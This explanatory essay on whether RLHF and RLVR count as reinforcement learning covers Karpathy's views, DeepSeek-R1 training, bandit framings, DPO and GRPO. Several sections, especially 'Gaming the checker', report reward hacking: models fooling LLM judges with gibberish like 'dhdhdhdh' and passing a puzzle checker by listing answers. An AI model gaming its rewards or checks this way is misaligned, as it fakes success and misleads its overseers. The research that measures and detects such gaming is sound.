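*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a related case, in which a judge model marks which criteria on a list an answer meets. The experimenters used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the criteria it newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share it marked wrongly rose from about 39% at first to about 65% by the end of training. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Before training, the judge had agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, so its accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its accuracy on answers selected to score well with it.

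### What changed with checked answers

A month after Karpathy's post, OpenAI released o1, which Willison (2025) treats as the start of the shift to RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then described in detail how such training can work. The developers first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. They skipped SFT because they feared that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could explore.

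The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, meaning a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Each GRPO step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among several answers. Allowing longer answers also contributed to the gain. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

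The KL penalty in this run had a tiny coefficient of 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point. They could allow this because they didn't use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, they had seen such reward models become subject to reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

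R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers built R1 with further stages of SFT and reinforcement learning. In the last stage they added reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used these preference rewards only for the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The same team, using the same optimiser, trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards and 400 steps on preference rewards. The comparison was not controlled, since the tasks and starting models differed, but it agrees closely with what Karpathy said about having to stop early.

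The short stage still helped, raising R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model meets people's requests, from 62.1 to 87.6, and on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on the AIME rose by less than two points. But AI judges score both preference tests, and DeepSeek had built the training pairs for its helpfulness model by using ArenaHard's prompt format to have another of its models compare answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching AI judges' preferences more closely.

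R1's developers have no comparable solution for writing and other tasks whose results can't be checked reliably. For these tasks, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Karpathy's later views

Karpathy was still unenthusiastic about reinforcement learning after reasoning models appeared. In a later post, he called its reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*. He still considered it a step up from SFT and expected its use to keep growing.

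Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "reinforcement learning is terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. He gave the example of a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training makes every token in those three attempts more probable, including any mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". At that success rate, checking an answer gives about 0.2 bits of information on average, however long the attempt was.

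This complaint differs from the one he made in 2024. It applies to RLHF, RLVR, and a Go program that learns only from wins and losses.

Karpathy also repeated his warning about learned judges, with a new example. A model being trained on mathematics suddenly began getting perfect scores from the language model grading it. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Karpathy doubted that one could train on such a judge for more than 10 or 20 steps before something like this happened. That estimate looks too pessimistic compared with the 400 steps in R1's recipe, although the two reward models are of different kinds.

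By December 2025, Karpathy was crediting RLVR with most of that year's progress. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes SFT and RLHF as short stages that need little computation. He wrote that RLVR could run far longer because its reward functions are "objective (non-gameable)".

### Gaming the checker

A model can game a reward that comes from checking the result. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about toy trains, some of which go east and some west. The task is to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker accepts a rule if it gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. But a model can also pass without finding a rule, by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", and so on).

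To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and ran the same output again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the test and 458 in the ten harder ones. Some of GPT-5's answers looked like rules but only listed particular cars.

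None of the models without RLVR took shortcuts, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the models differ in many other ways. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. Midway through training, the model trained with the ordinary checker began passing more often than it actually found a rule, and the gap kept widening. With the other checker, the gap stayed near zero. These results come from one type of puzzle, but they show that an exact program can reward the wrong thing, as a neural network can.

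Researchers disagree about how much harm faulty checkers do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) sets out two accounts. In one, RLVR still works when up to 20% of verdicts are wrong, and any gaming comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies even slight gaming. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests that random errors may be tolerable, while the effect of systematic errors can't be predicted from the error rate. This distinction may reconcile the two accounts.

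Systematic checker errors can distort the policy-gradient update more than random ones. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.2, so the average update still favours correct answers, but more weakly. Now suppose the checker's only error is that it always accepts one trick. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and uses the trick once in a hundred, ten of every eleven rewarded answers are tricks. Training then makes the trick more common, even though the checker is wrong on only 1% of attempts at that problem. This may be why Helff and colleagues found most shortcuts on the hardest puzzles.

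*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that average reward can then keep rising while the share of correct answers falls. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern for reward models.

### Whether a poor reward disqualifies RLHF

The main reply to Karpathy is that reinforcement learning, by definition, requires a reward, but the reward doesn't have to accurately measure what the developers want. If it measures that badly, the program still learns by reinforcement learning, but it learns the wrong thing. On this view, RLHF is still reinforcement learning, though a weak form of it.

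The last stage of R1's training supports the reply. A single GRPO run used rule-based rewards for some prompts and reward models for others. If only training on true rewards counted as reinforcement learning, the run would have switched between reinforcement learning and something else from one prompt to the next. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that a clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is rare in practice because developers now mix rewards.

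The two training runs on toy trains give another reason to doubt the stricter rule, which makes a true reward part of the definition of reinforcement learning. The runs differed only in whether the checker renamed the trains, but under this rule only one of them would count, and nobody could have told which one until someone noticed the shortcut.

Over-optimisation is a sign of strong selection for a score, whether or not any learning takes place. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training, yet it also finds inputs that fool a large network. This weakens another argument for the same side, that RLHF must be searching effectively if it can find such inputs.

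The reply doesn't refute most of Karpathy's practical point. His claim that AlphaGo would not have worked nearly as well with RLHF doesn't depend on how RL is defined. It depends on how long a program can train before its score and its real performance diverge. A program can train indefinitely to win under the rules of Go without this happening. With a reward model, the two eventually diverge, and with a checker, they diverge once the model finds a trick that the checker accepts. By that measure, "just barely RL" is a fair description of RLHF as it stood in 2024, though Karpathy goes too far when he says at the end of the same post that it is "not RL".

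He calls nonsense that the reward model scores highly "adversarial examples", but that does not make RLHF adversarial training, because the reward model normally stays fixed while the language model learns.

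## One decision or many: the bandit argument and the missing environment

Karpathy's complaint concerned the reward. Another objection, that RLHF may not involve a sequence of decisions, would stand even if the reward model were perfect. In RLHF the language model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that answer. In Go, each move a program makes changes the position it faces next. If reinforcement learning is about sequences of decisions, whether RLHF qualifies depends on what counts as an action.

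### Two ways to count the actions

In the token view, each token is an action, and the transition just appends it to the text so far. In the sequence view, the whole answer is the single action of a contextual bandit.

For the standard update, the choice makes no difference. Suppose the prompt $x$ asks for the capital of France and the model answers with three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris", to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the answer is their product, 0.36, so its logarithm is a sum:

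$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \log \pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

In the sequence view, the answer earns a reward $R$ and the update is $R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. In the token view, a policy gradient weights each action by the sum of the rewards from that point on. The three rewards are 0, 0 and $R$, so without discounting each token gets the weight $R$:

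$$R\,\nabla\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + R\,\nabla\log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + R\,\nabla\log \pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) = R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The two updates are identical. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, derives the same result for answers of any length. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this result. In the token view, the baseline may depend on the text so far, which changes the noise in the estimate but not its average. According to Lambert, code for the sequence view computes one score per answer, relative to the baseline, and copies it to every token.

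The equality holds only if rewards are not discounted and the samples come from the current model. With a discount factor of 0.9, the usual implementation would weight the three tokens by $0.81R$, $0.9R$ and $R$. When the samples are slightly out of date, developers correct for the change in probabilities. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the two views' corrections estimate different gradients. If each of the three tokens has become 10% more probable, the sequence view multiplies the whole update by $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$, while the token view multiplies each token's part by 1.1.

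The sequence-level correction gives the right gradient on average, but it multiplies the ratios for every token. A 1% difference on each of 1,000 tokens becomes a factor of about 21,000, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. The token-level correction is much steadier, but it doesn't correct the distribution of partial texts, which still come from the older model. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies it as a first-order approximation that works while the two models stay close. The choice of view therefore has engineering consequences, but they don't settle which view is the true description.

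### Whether one decision is enough

The best-known statement of the objection is Mischa Panchenko's *RLHF without RL* (2024), a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Panchenko grants that an answer can formally be described as a sequence of actions. But he argues that there is no reward before the answer is complete, and that the model can just as well be seen as mapping prompts directly to distributions over answers. He concludes that RLHF is at best "single-step, immediate-reward RL", or a contextual bandit.

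Several researchers who work on RLHF also describe it as a bandit problem. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, first formulate the problem token by token, then observe that a discount factor of 1 and a single score at the end turn it into a contextual bandit. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the whole answer may be the more appropriate unit, because the reward only exists once the answer is complete. Cai adds that developers draw prompts independently from a fixed dataset. In full reinforcement learning, an agent must also steer towards states where more reward is available, but a model that answers isolated prompts cannot influence which prompt it gets next.

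This last point is probably weaker than it looks. The next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer, but the next game of Go doesn't depend on the last game either, and a prompt corresponds to a game's opening position. Whether there is anything to steer depends on what happens between the prompt and the end of the answer, where early tokens clearly constrain later ones.

A late reward doesn't make a problem a bandit either, since the stones game also gives its reward only at the end. A series of decisions can be rewritten as one when nothing unexpected happens along the way. Each twist of a Rubik's cube, for example, has a known effect, so one could write out all the twists in advance and call the list one action. That description would be legitimate but rather unhelpful for learning to solve the cube, because it hides the fact that many lists begin with the same twists.

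Fine-tuning a language model still differs from harder reinforcement learning problems, such as controlling a robot that has to learn how the world reacts to its movements. When a language model writes an answer, the next state is the old text plus one more token, so only the reward is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this as the main appeal of the bandit description, because there is no need to explore the environment's dynamics, which permits simpler methods such as DPO.

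Sources disagree on whether bandit problems count as reinforcement learning. Cai calls the bandit problem "a simplified version of the general RL problem", while *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) contrasts bandits with reinforcement learning because they have no state transitions. Sutton and Barto's definition, as noted earlier, allows one-step problems, and Panchenko's own phrase puts RLHF at the simplest end of reinforcement learning. The bandit argument by itself therefore shows only that RLHF is an easy kind of reinforcement learning in one respect.

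### Dividing the credit within an answer

There is quite a lot to gain from working out which of an answer's tokens earned the reward, so the answer is not one indivisible action.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an inconsistency in ordinary RLHF. Developers fit the reward model as if the answer were a single action, and then optimise it with PPO, which estimates values token by token. The researchers show that DPO, although its inventors derived it as a bandit method, also has a token-level reading. Each token has an implicit reward,

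$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which is positive if training made the token more probable in that position and negative if it made it less probable. The sum over an answer is the answer's total score, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of an online post by someone who had been offered a salary of 38k for an entry-level job. In the summary, they changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the altered tokens and barely changed elsewhere, even though the training data contained only preferences between whole summaries. The example is hand-picked and comes from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and they present it as an early sign that calls for larger studies.

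In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) use such token scores as rewards for PPO. They train one model with DPO, then use its implicit rewards to score every token written by a second model, which they train with PPO. With this method, Llama-3-8B had a length-adjusted score of 27.0 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5 for ordinary PPO, and a style-adjusted score of 20.3 on ArenaHard, compared with 16.2. The method matched ordinary PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

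They also prove that token rewards can greatly shorten the search for the best answer. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and answers of length $H$, a learner given only whole-answer scores may have to try all $A^H$ answers. In their setting, the token rewards are the log-probabilities of a strong model, which gives the best answer a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner given these rewards needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries, because it can discard every answer whose opening is already too improbable. With a vocabulary of two tokens, answers of length three and $\xi = 1$, that means at most four tries instead of eight.

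The proof assumes that correct token rewards are available, which is a strong assumption because people compare whole answers. The experiments estimate token scores from those comparisons, so the gain comes from making better use of the same comparisons.

Similar methods work with checked answers. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem. It makes a mistake that lowers its chance to 0.2, corrects it, which raises the chance to 0.8, and then finishes correctly. A GRPO-style update with a baseline of 0.5 gives every token a weight of +0.5, including those in the mistake. An update based on the changes in the chance of success gives the mistake −0.3, the correction +0.6 and the finish +0.2. These weights sum to the same 0.5, but the update now makes the mistake less probable. This addresses Karpathy's complaint that a correct final answer reinforces the wrong steps on the way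 to it.

Those chances are hard to estimate. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) let the estimating network read other attempts at the same problem and their results. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new attempts, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 9.5% to 29.3%. GRPO, which uses no value network, reached 19.0%. The same update with an ordinary value network reached only 11.5%, so in this experiment poor estimates were worse than none. The estimating network had first learned from a large stock of earlier attempts, and the experiment covers only one small model and mathematics.

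These results show that the parts of an action matter for learning, but I don't think they refute the bandit description. A bandit problem whose actions have parts is still a bandit problem, usually called bandit structured prediction.

### Where new information comes from

Panchenko considers the flow of information "even more troubling" than the missing sequence of decisions. In online reinforcement learning, an agent gets new information from its environment. In RLHF, he argues, the environment consists of the policy itself. The model writes the answers, and a reward model fitted beforehand scores them. The only information the language model did not already contain is in people's rankings, and nobody collects more of those during optimisation. He therefore concludes that RLHF is not "really (online) RL" and is closer to supervised learning or offline reinforcement learning.

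The premise describes a common training method, but not all of them. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, the current policy wrote the texts that people judged, and those judgments changed the reward. This feedback is an environment in Panchenko's sense, though a slow one. The new comparisons helped on only some of the tasks.

A checker can also bring in facts the model lacked. Suppose a prompt asks which of four settings makes an installed program start, and the model gives each a probability of 25%. The checker tries the chosen setting on the machine. About a quarter of the samples succeed, and the update makes the working setting more probable. That fact is only two bits of information, but it came from the machine rather than from the pretraining text or a labeller. The task is also a one-step bandit, so Panchenko's bandit argument can apply to a method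 even when his information argument does not.

Mathematics is less clear-cut. The sum of the primes below 20 follows from the question, so strictly, a checker that knows the answer is 77 adds nothing, but in practice it adds a result the model may not have worked out. Manvi and colleagues measured something close to this by training value networks to match the estimates of their best one. On new problems, the correlation with those estimates was 0.57 when a network saw only the problem and the attempt, and 0.70 when it also saw the correct answer.

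The strict sense would also exclude AlphaZero. The rules of chess determine the result of every possible line of play, and AlphaZero had the rules from the start. A large enough computer could have deduced everything AlphaZero learned from self-play, but no such computer exists, so self-play was the way to find out. One can defend RLHF the same way. A frozen reward model fixes the score of every possible answer, but nobody has calculated those scores, and sampling finds the high ones.

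The defence justifies the label, but it does not answer the more useful part of Panchenko's argument. AlphaZero learned more about chess by playing it, whereas a language model sampling against a frozen reward model learns more about the reward model. Nothing in the loop can correct the resulting over-optimisation, so the obvious remedies are fresh comparisons or a real check.

### What changes when the model uses tools

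Panchenko made an exception for settings with "an actual environment", such as tool use and robotics. Training of this kind has since become a field in itself. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) survey more than five hundred works in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* and make a similar distinction. They call single-answer training a degenerate Markov decision process with one step, whether the reward comes from a preference model or a rule-based checker. They model agents as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent takes many steps and sees only part of the state. Agents can produce text and also issue commands that fetch information or change something.

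A short episode shows the difference. A user asks how many orders a certain customer placed in May, and the model can query the shop's database. Write $h_t$ for everything the model has read and written before its $t$-th action, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for an observation. The first action, $a_1$, is a query that looks for a column called "customer". The database returns an error, $o_2$, which lists the real column names, among them "client_id". The second query, $a_2$, uses that name, and the database returns the number 4 as $o_3$. The model's last action, $a_3$, reports four orders and earns a reward of 1. Given the question, the probability of this episode is

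$$\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\; P(o_2 \mid h_1, a_1)\; \pi(a_2 \mid h_2)\; P(o_3 \mid h_2, a_2)\; \pi(a_3 \mid h_3).$$

The two factors marked $P$ belong to the database. They don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and the update is the familiar one:

$$R\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_1 \mid h_1) + \nabla\log\pi(a_2 \mid h_2) + \nabla\log\pi(a_3 \mid h_3)\big].$$

The problem is now different, although the formula has hardly changed. If the model had written everything at once, it would have had to guess both the column name and the number of orders. Now the right second query depends on text that the model did not write and could not have predicted. The first query also affects what the model reads, so a query that fails but returns useful information can be worth more than one that fails silently. We can no longer list the actions in advance, as we could with the Rubik's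 cube, and at most could list a plan for every possible reply.

It still doesn't matter whether an action is a token or a whole turn. For tasks with several turns, *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-by-token description and a turn-by-turn description, and any policy has the same value in both. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats a whole turn as one action and still gets a standard Markov decision process. These tasks aren't bandit problems because outside text arrives between the turns.

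Training on such episodes does seem to teach something specific to making a sequence of decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on interactive tasks. They then put the trained and original models in identical situations, inserted a wrong action, and let both continue. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the original 38.6%. In a programming task with feedback over several turns, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%.

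When no error was inserted, the trained model's next action was no better than the original model's, beating it in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in the programming task. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. The trained model's advantage also shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks the original model did better.

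The database episode suggests one reason. If the other attempts at that question fail, the update reinforces everything in the successful one, including the mistaken first query. Training then rewards recovering from a mistake without discouraging the mistake. In line with this, exact rewards for each step made performance in FrozenLake much less dependent on the number of turns. Few real tasks offer such rewards, and badly designed ones hurt performance. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found that naive rewards for each turn lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points.

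Training on many turns also doesn't guarantee better learning. In a controlled comparison, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that multi-turn training data made a model slightly worse at multi-turn tool use, while single-turn data largely preserved its ability. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper suggests the quality of the recorded episodes as the cause.

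Training over many turns does not guarantee an external environment, either. *CM2* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools over many steps and beats its supervised counterpart by 8 to 12 points on three benchmarks. But another language model simulates the tools, because real ones are costly to build and maintain. The trained model does make a sequence of decisions and read text that it did not write. However, if the simulator is wrong about how a real database behaves, more turns with the simulator will not reveal the error.

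## Whether supervised training can replace the reinforcement learning step

In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, showed how to train a language model on human preferences with an ordinary classification loss. The method, DPO, has the same objective as RLHF but needs no separate reward model, sampling during training or policy gradient, which makes the reinforcement learning in RLHF look optional. In 2025, other researchers argued that training reasoning models with GRPO is also effectively supervised learning. The mathematics behind both arguments is mostly sound, but it describes how a model learns from a given set of answers, not whether it matters who wrote those answers and when.

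### A formula for the best policy

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Written out as an average over the policy's answers, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

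The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to 1 over all answers. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The whole objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

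Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the worse one a probability of 0.9 and the better one 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of 0.55 for the worse answer and 0.45 for the better one. Raising the better answer's probability further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave the better answer would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of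 1.15, for a total of −0.15. That is worse than the unchanged reference model, which scores 0.1, and the best policy, which scores 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the better answer's probability would rise above 0.999, and with $\beta$ at 2 it would reach only about 0.15.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different answers of just 20 tokens. RLHF avoids this problem by sampling answers and improving the policy step by step, without computing $\pi^*$.

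### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and rescaling, and the formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) therefore treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 against the better answer. The evidence favours it by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7.39 against it, which again gives it a probability of 0.45. Training with a KL penalty moves the model towards this posterior. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is hard to compute with the closest one that is practical to work with.

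Filtering samples from the reference model can reach the same target without training. The filter keeps every sample of the better answer and keeps each sample of the worse one with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so 45% of the samples kept are the better answer. Korbak and colleagues class this kind of filtering as another way to sample from a posterior.

They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, and the resulting model would lose its variety and its ability to express uncertainty. They concede that in translation or summarisation it may be reasonable to want only the best output. Their main evidence is that maximising reward without the penalty makes text degenerate,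 while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that reward maximisation contributes little to its success.

That conclusion has held up less well than the derivation. R1-Zero's developers used a tiny KL coefficient and kept replacing the reference model, and accuracy rose for thousands of steps. When a checker accepts only correct answers, a model that concentrates on correct answers is roughly what the developers want. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty works much like stopping training early, although *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that PPO separately limits the size of each step. A model whose training stopped early has not reached $\pi^*$, so the posterior describes where training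 is heading and may describe the resulting model poorly.

The formula also fits single answers better than it fits agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole episodes. But if an agent relies on a search engine that is down half the time, reweighting whole episodes by their reward would raise the probability that the engine is working, which no change to the model's parameters can do.

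### DPO in three steps

RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues go the other way and ask which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards counts. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the sum that nobody could compute disappears:

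$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Finally, put the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

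$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big).$$

The two-answer example can be used to check this. The better answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45, so its log-ratio times $\beta$ is 0.75. The worse answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.55, which gives −0.25. The difference is 1, which equals the gap in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. If DPO were trained on many comparisons with that split, its loss would be lowest when the better answer's probability is 0.45, which also maximizes the RLHF objective.

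The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one by an equal amount. It is scaled by a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarising and at answering single messages.

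In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF and that most open models had only been through SFT. DPO's loss takes about four lines of code, and several well-known open models had used DPO by the autumn of 2023.

### What DPO does and does not show about RLHF

DPO pursues the RLHF objective without a reinforcement learning method. This doesn't mean that PPO-based RLHF isn't reinforcement learning, although Panchenko took it to suggest this. PPO still trains the model on scores for answers the model sampled itself. Similarly, a robot that learned a maze by trial and error still learned it that way, even if a shortest-path algorithm can also solve it.

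The equivalence also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices, that the language model can represent the best policy, and that the comparisons cover the answers the model might give. In practice, a dataset covers few of those answers, with perhaps one pair per prompt, and the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers in that pair.

Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.08 to 0.01. The first probability has halved and the second has fallen to an eighth of its original value, so the margin is $\beta \log 4$. Raising the chosen answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 and leaving the rejected answer's unchanged would give the same loss. But in the first case, a probability of 0.12 has moved to answers that nobody compared, which may be worse than either. Lambert shows a training run of a small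 open model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens even though the chosen answers can become less probable. An on-policy method would soon sample the answers that had gained probability, and the reward model would score them.

Lambert adds that the dataset and $\beta$ fix how far DPO will move the model. Developers using online reinforcement learning can change the penalty during training.

### GRPO as supervised learning

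The sharpest version of the claim about reasoning models comes from Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?* Their target is GRPO as DeepSeek used it for R1. Besides subtracting the group's average reward, the standard version of GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. An answer's weight, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (These figures use the population standard deviation, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). The sample version would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

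Samineni and colleagues say that two structural assumptions make the Markov decision process behind this training degenerate:

- The state is just the sequence of actions so far, since each token the model writes becomes part of its context.
- The reward comes only at the end, and the method spreads it evenly over all the tokens, so it never works out which ones mattered.

They then simplify the GRPO objective. They drop the KL penalty, which others had found to have little effect, and assume that no token's probability has changed enough to trigger GRPO's limit on step size. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the advantage moves outside the sum over tokens. Correct answers to a prompt all share one positive advantage $A^+$ and wrong answers share one negative advantage $A^-$. Leaving aside corrections for answer length and slightly outdated samples, the update for $G$ answers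 is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + A^- \sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Each term in the GRPO gradient contains the SFT gradient multiplied by a weight. This is the basis for the claim that GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers.

To test this, they trained two small Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on two tasks. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. In Countdown, a model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They compared GRPO with versions of "filtered iterative" SFT that used only the correct answers, only the wrong ones, or both.

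| Task | Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.5B | 0.6% | about 65% |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 22.7% | about 85% |
| Countdown | 0.5B | 4.5% | about 45% |
| Countdown | 1.5B | 9.7% | about 70% |

On GSM8K, every method reached about the accuracy shown. On Countdown, GRPO and SFT on both correct and wrong answers performed similarly. SFT on correct answers alone scored slightly higher than GRPO with the smaller model and lower with the larger one, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Training on wrong answers alone did much worse. Samineni and colleagues ran only two random seeds, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

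### What the supervised baselines have in common with GRPO

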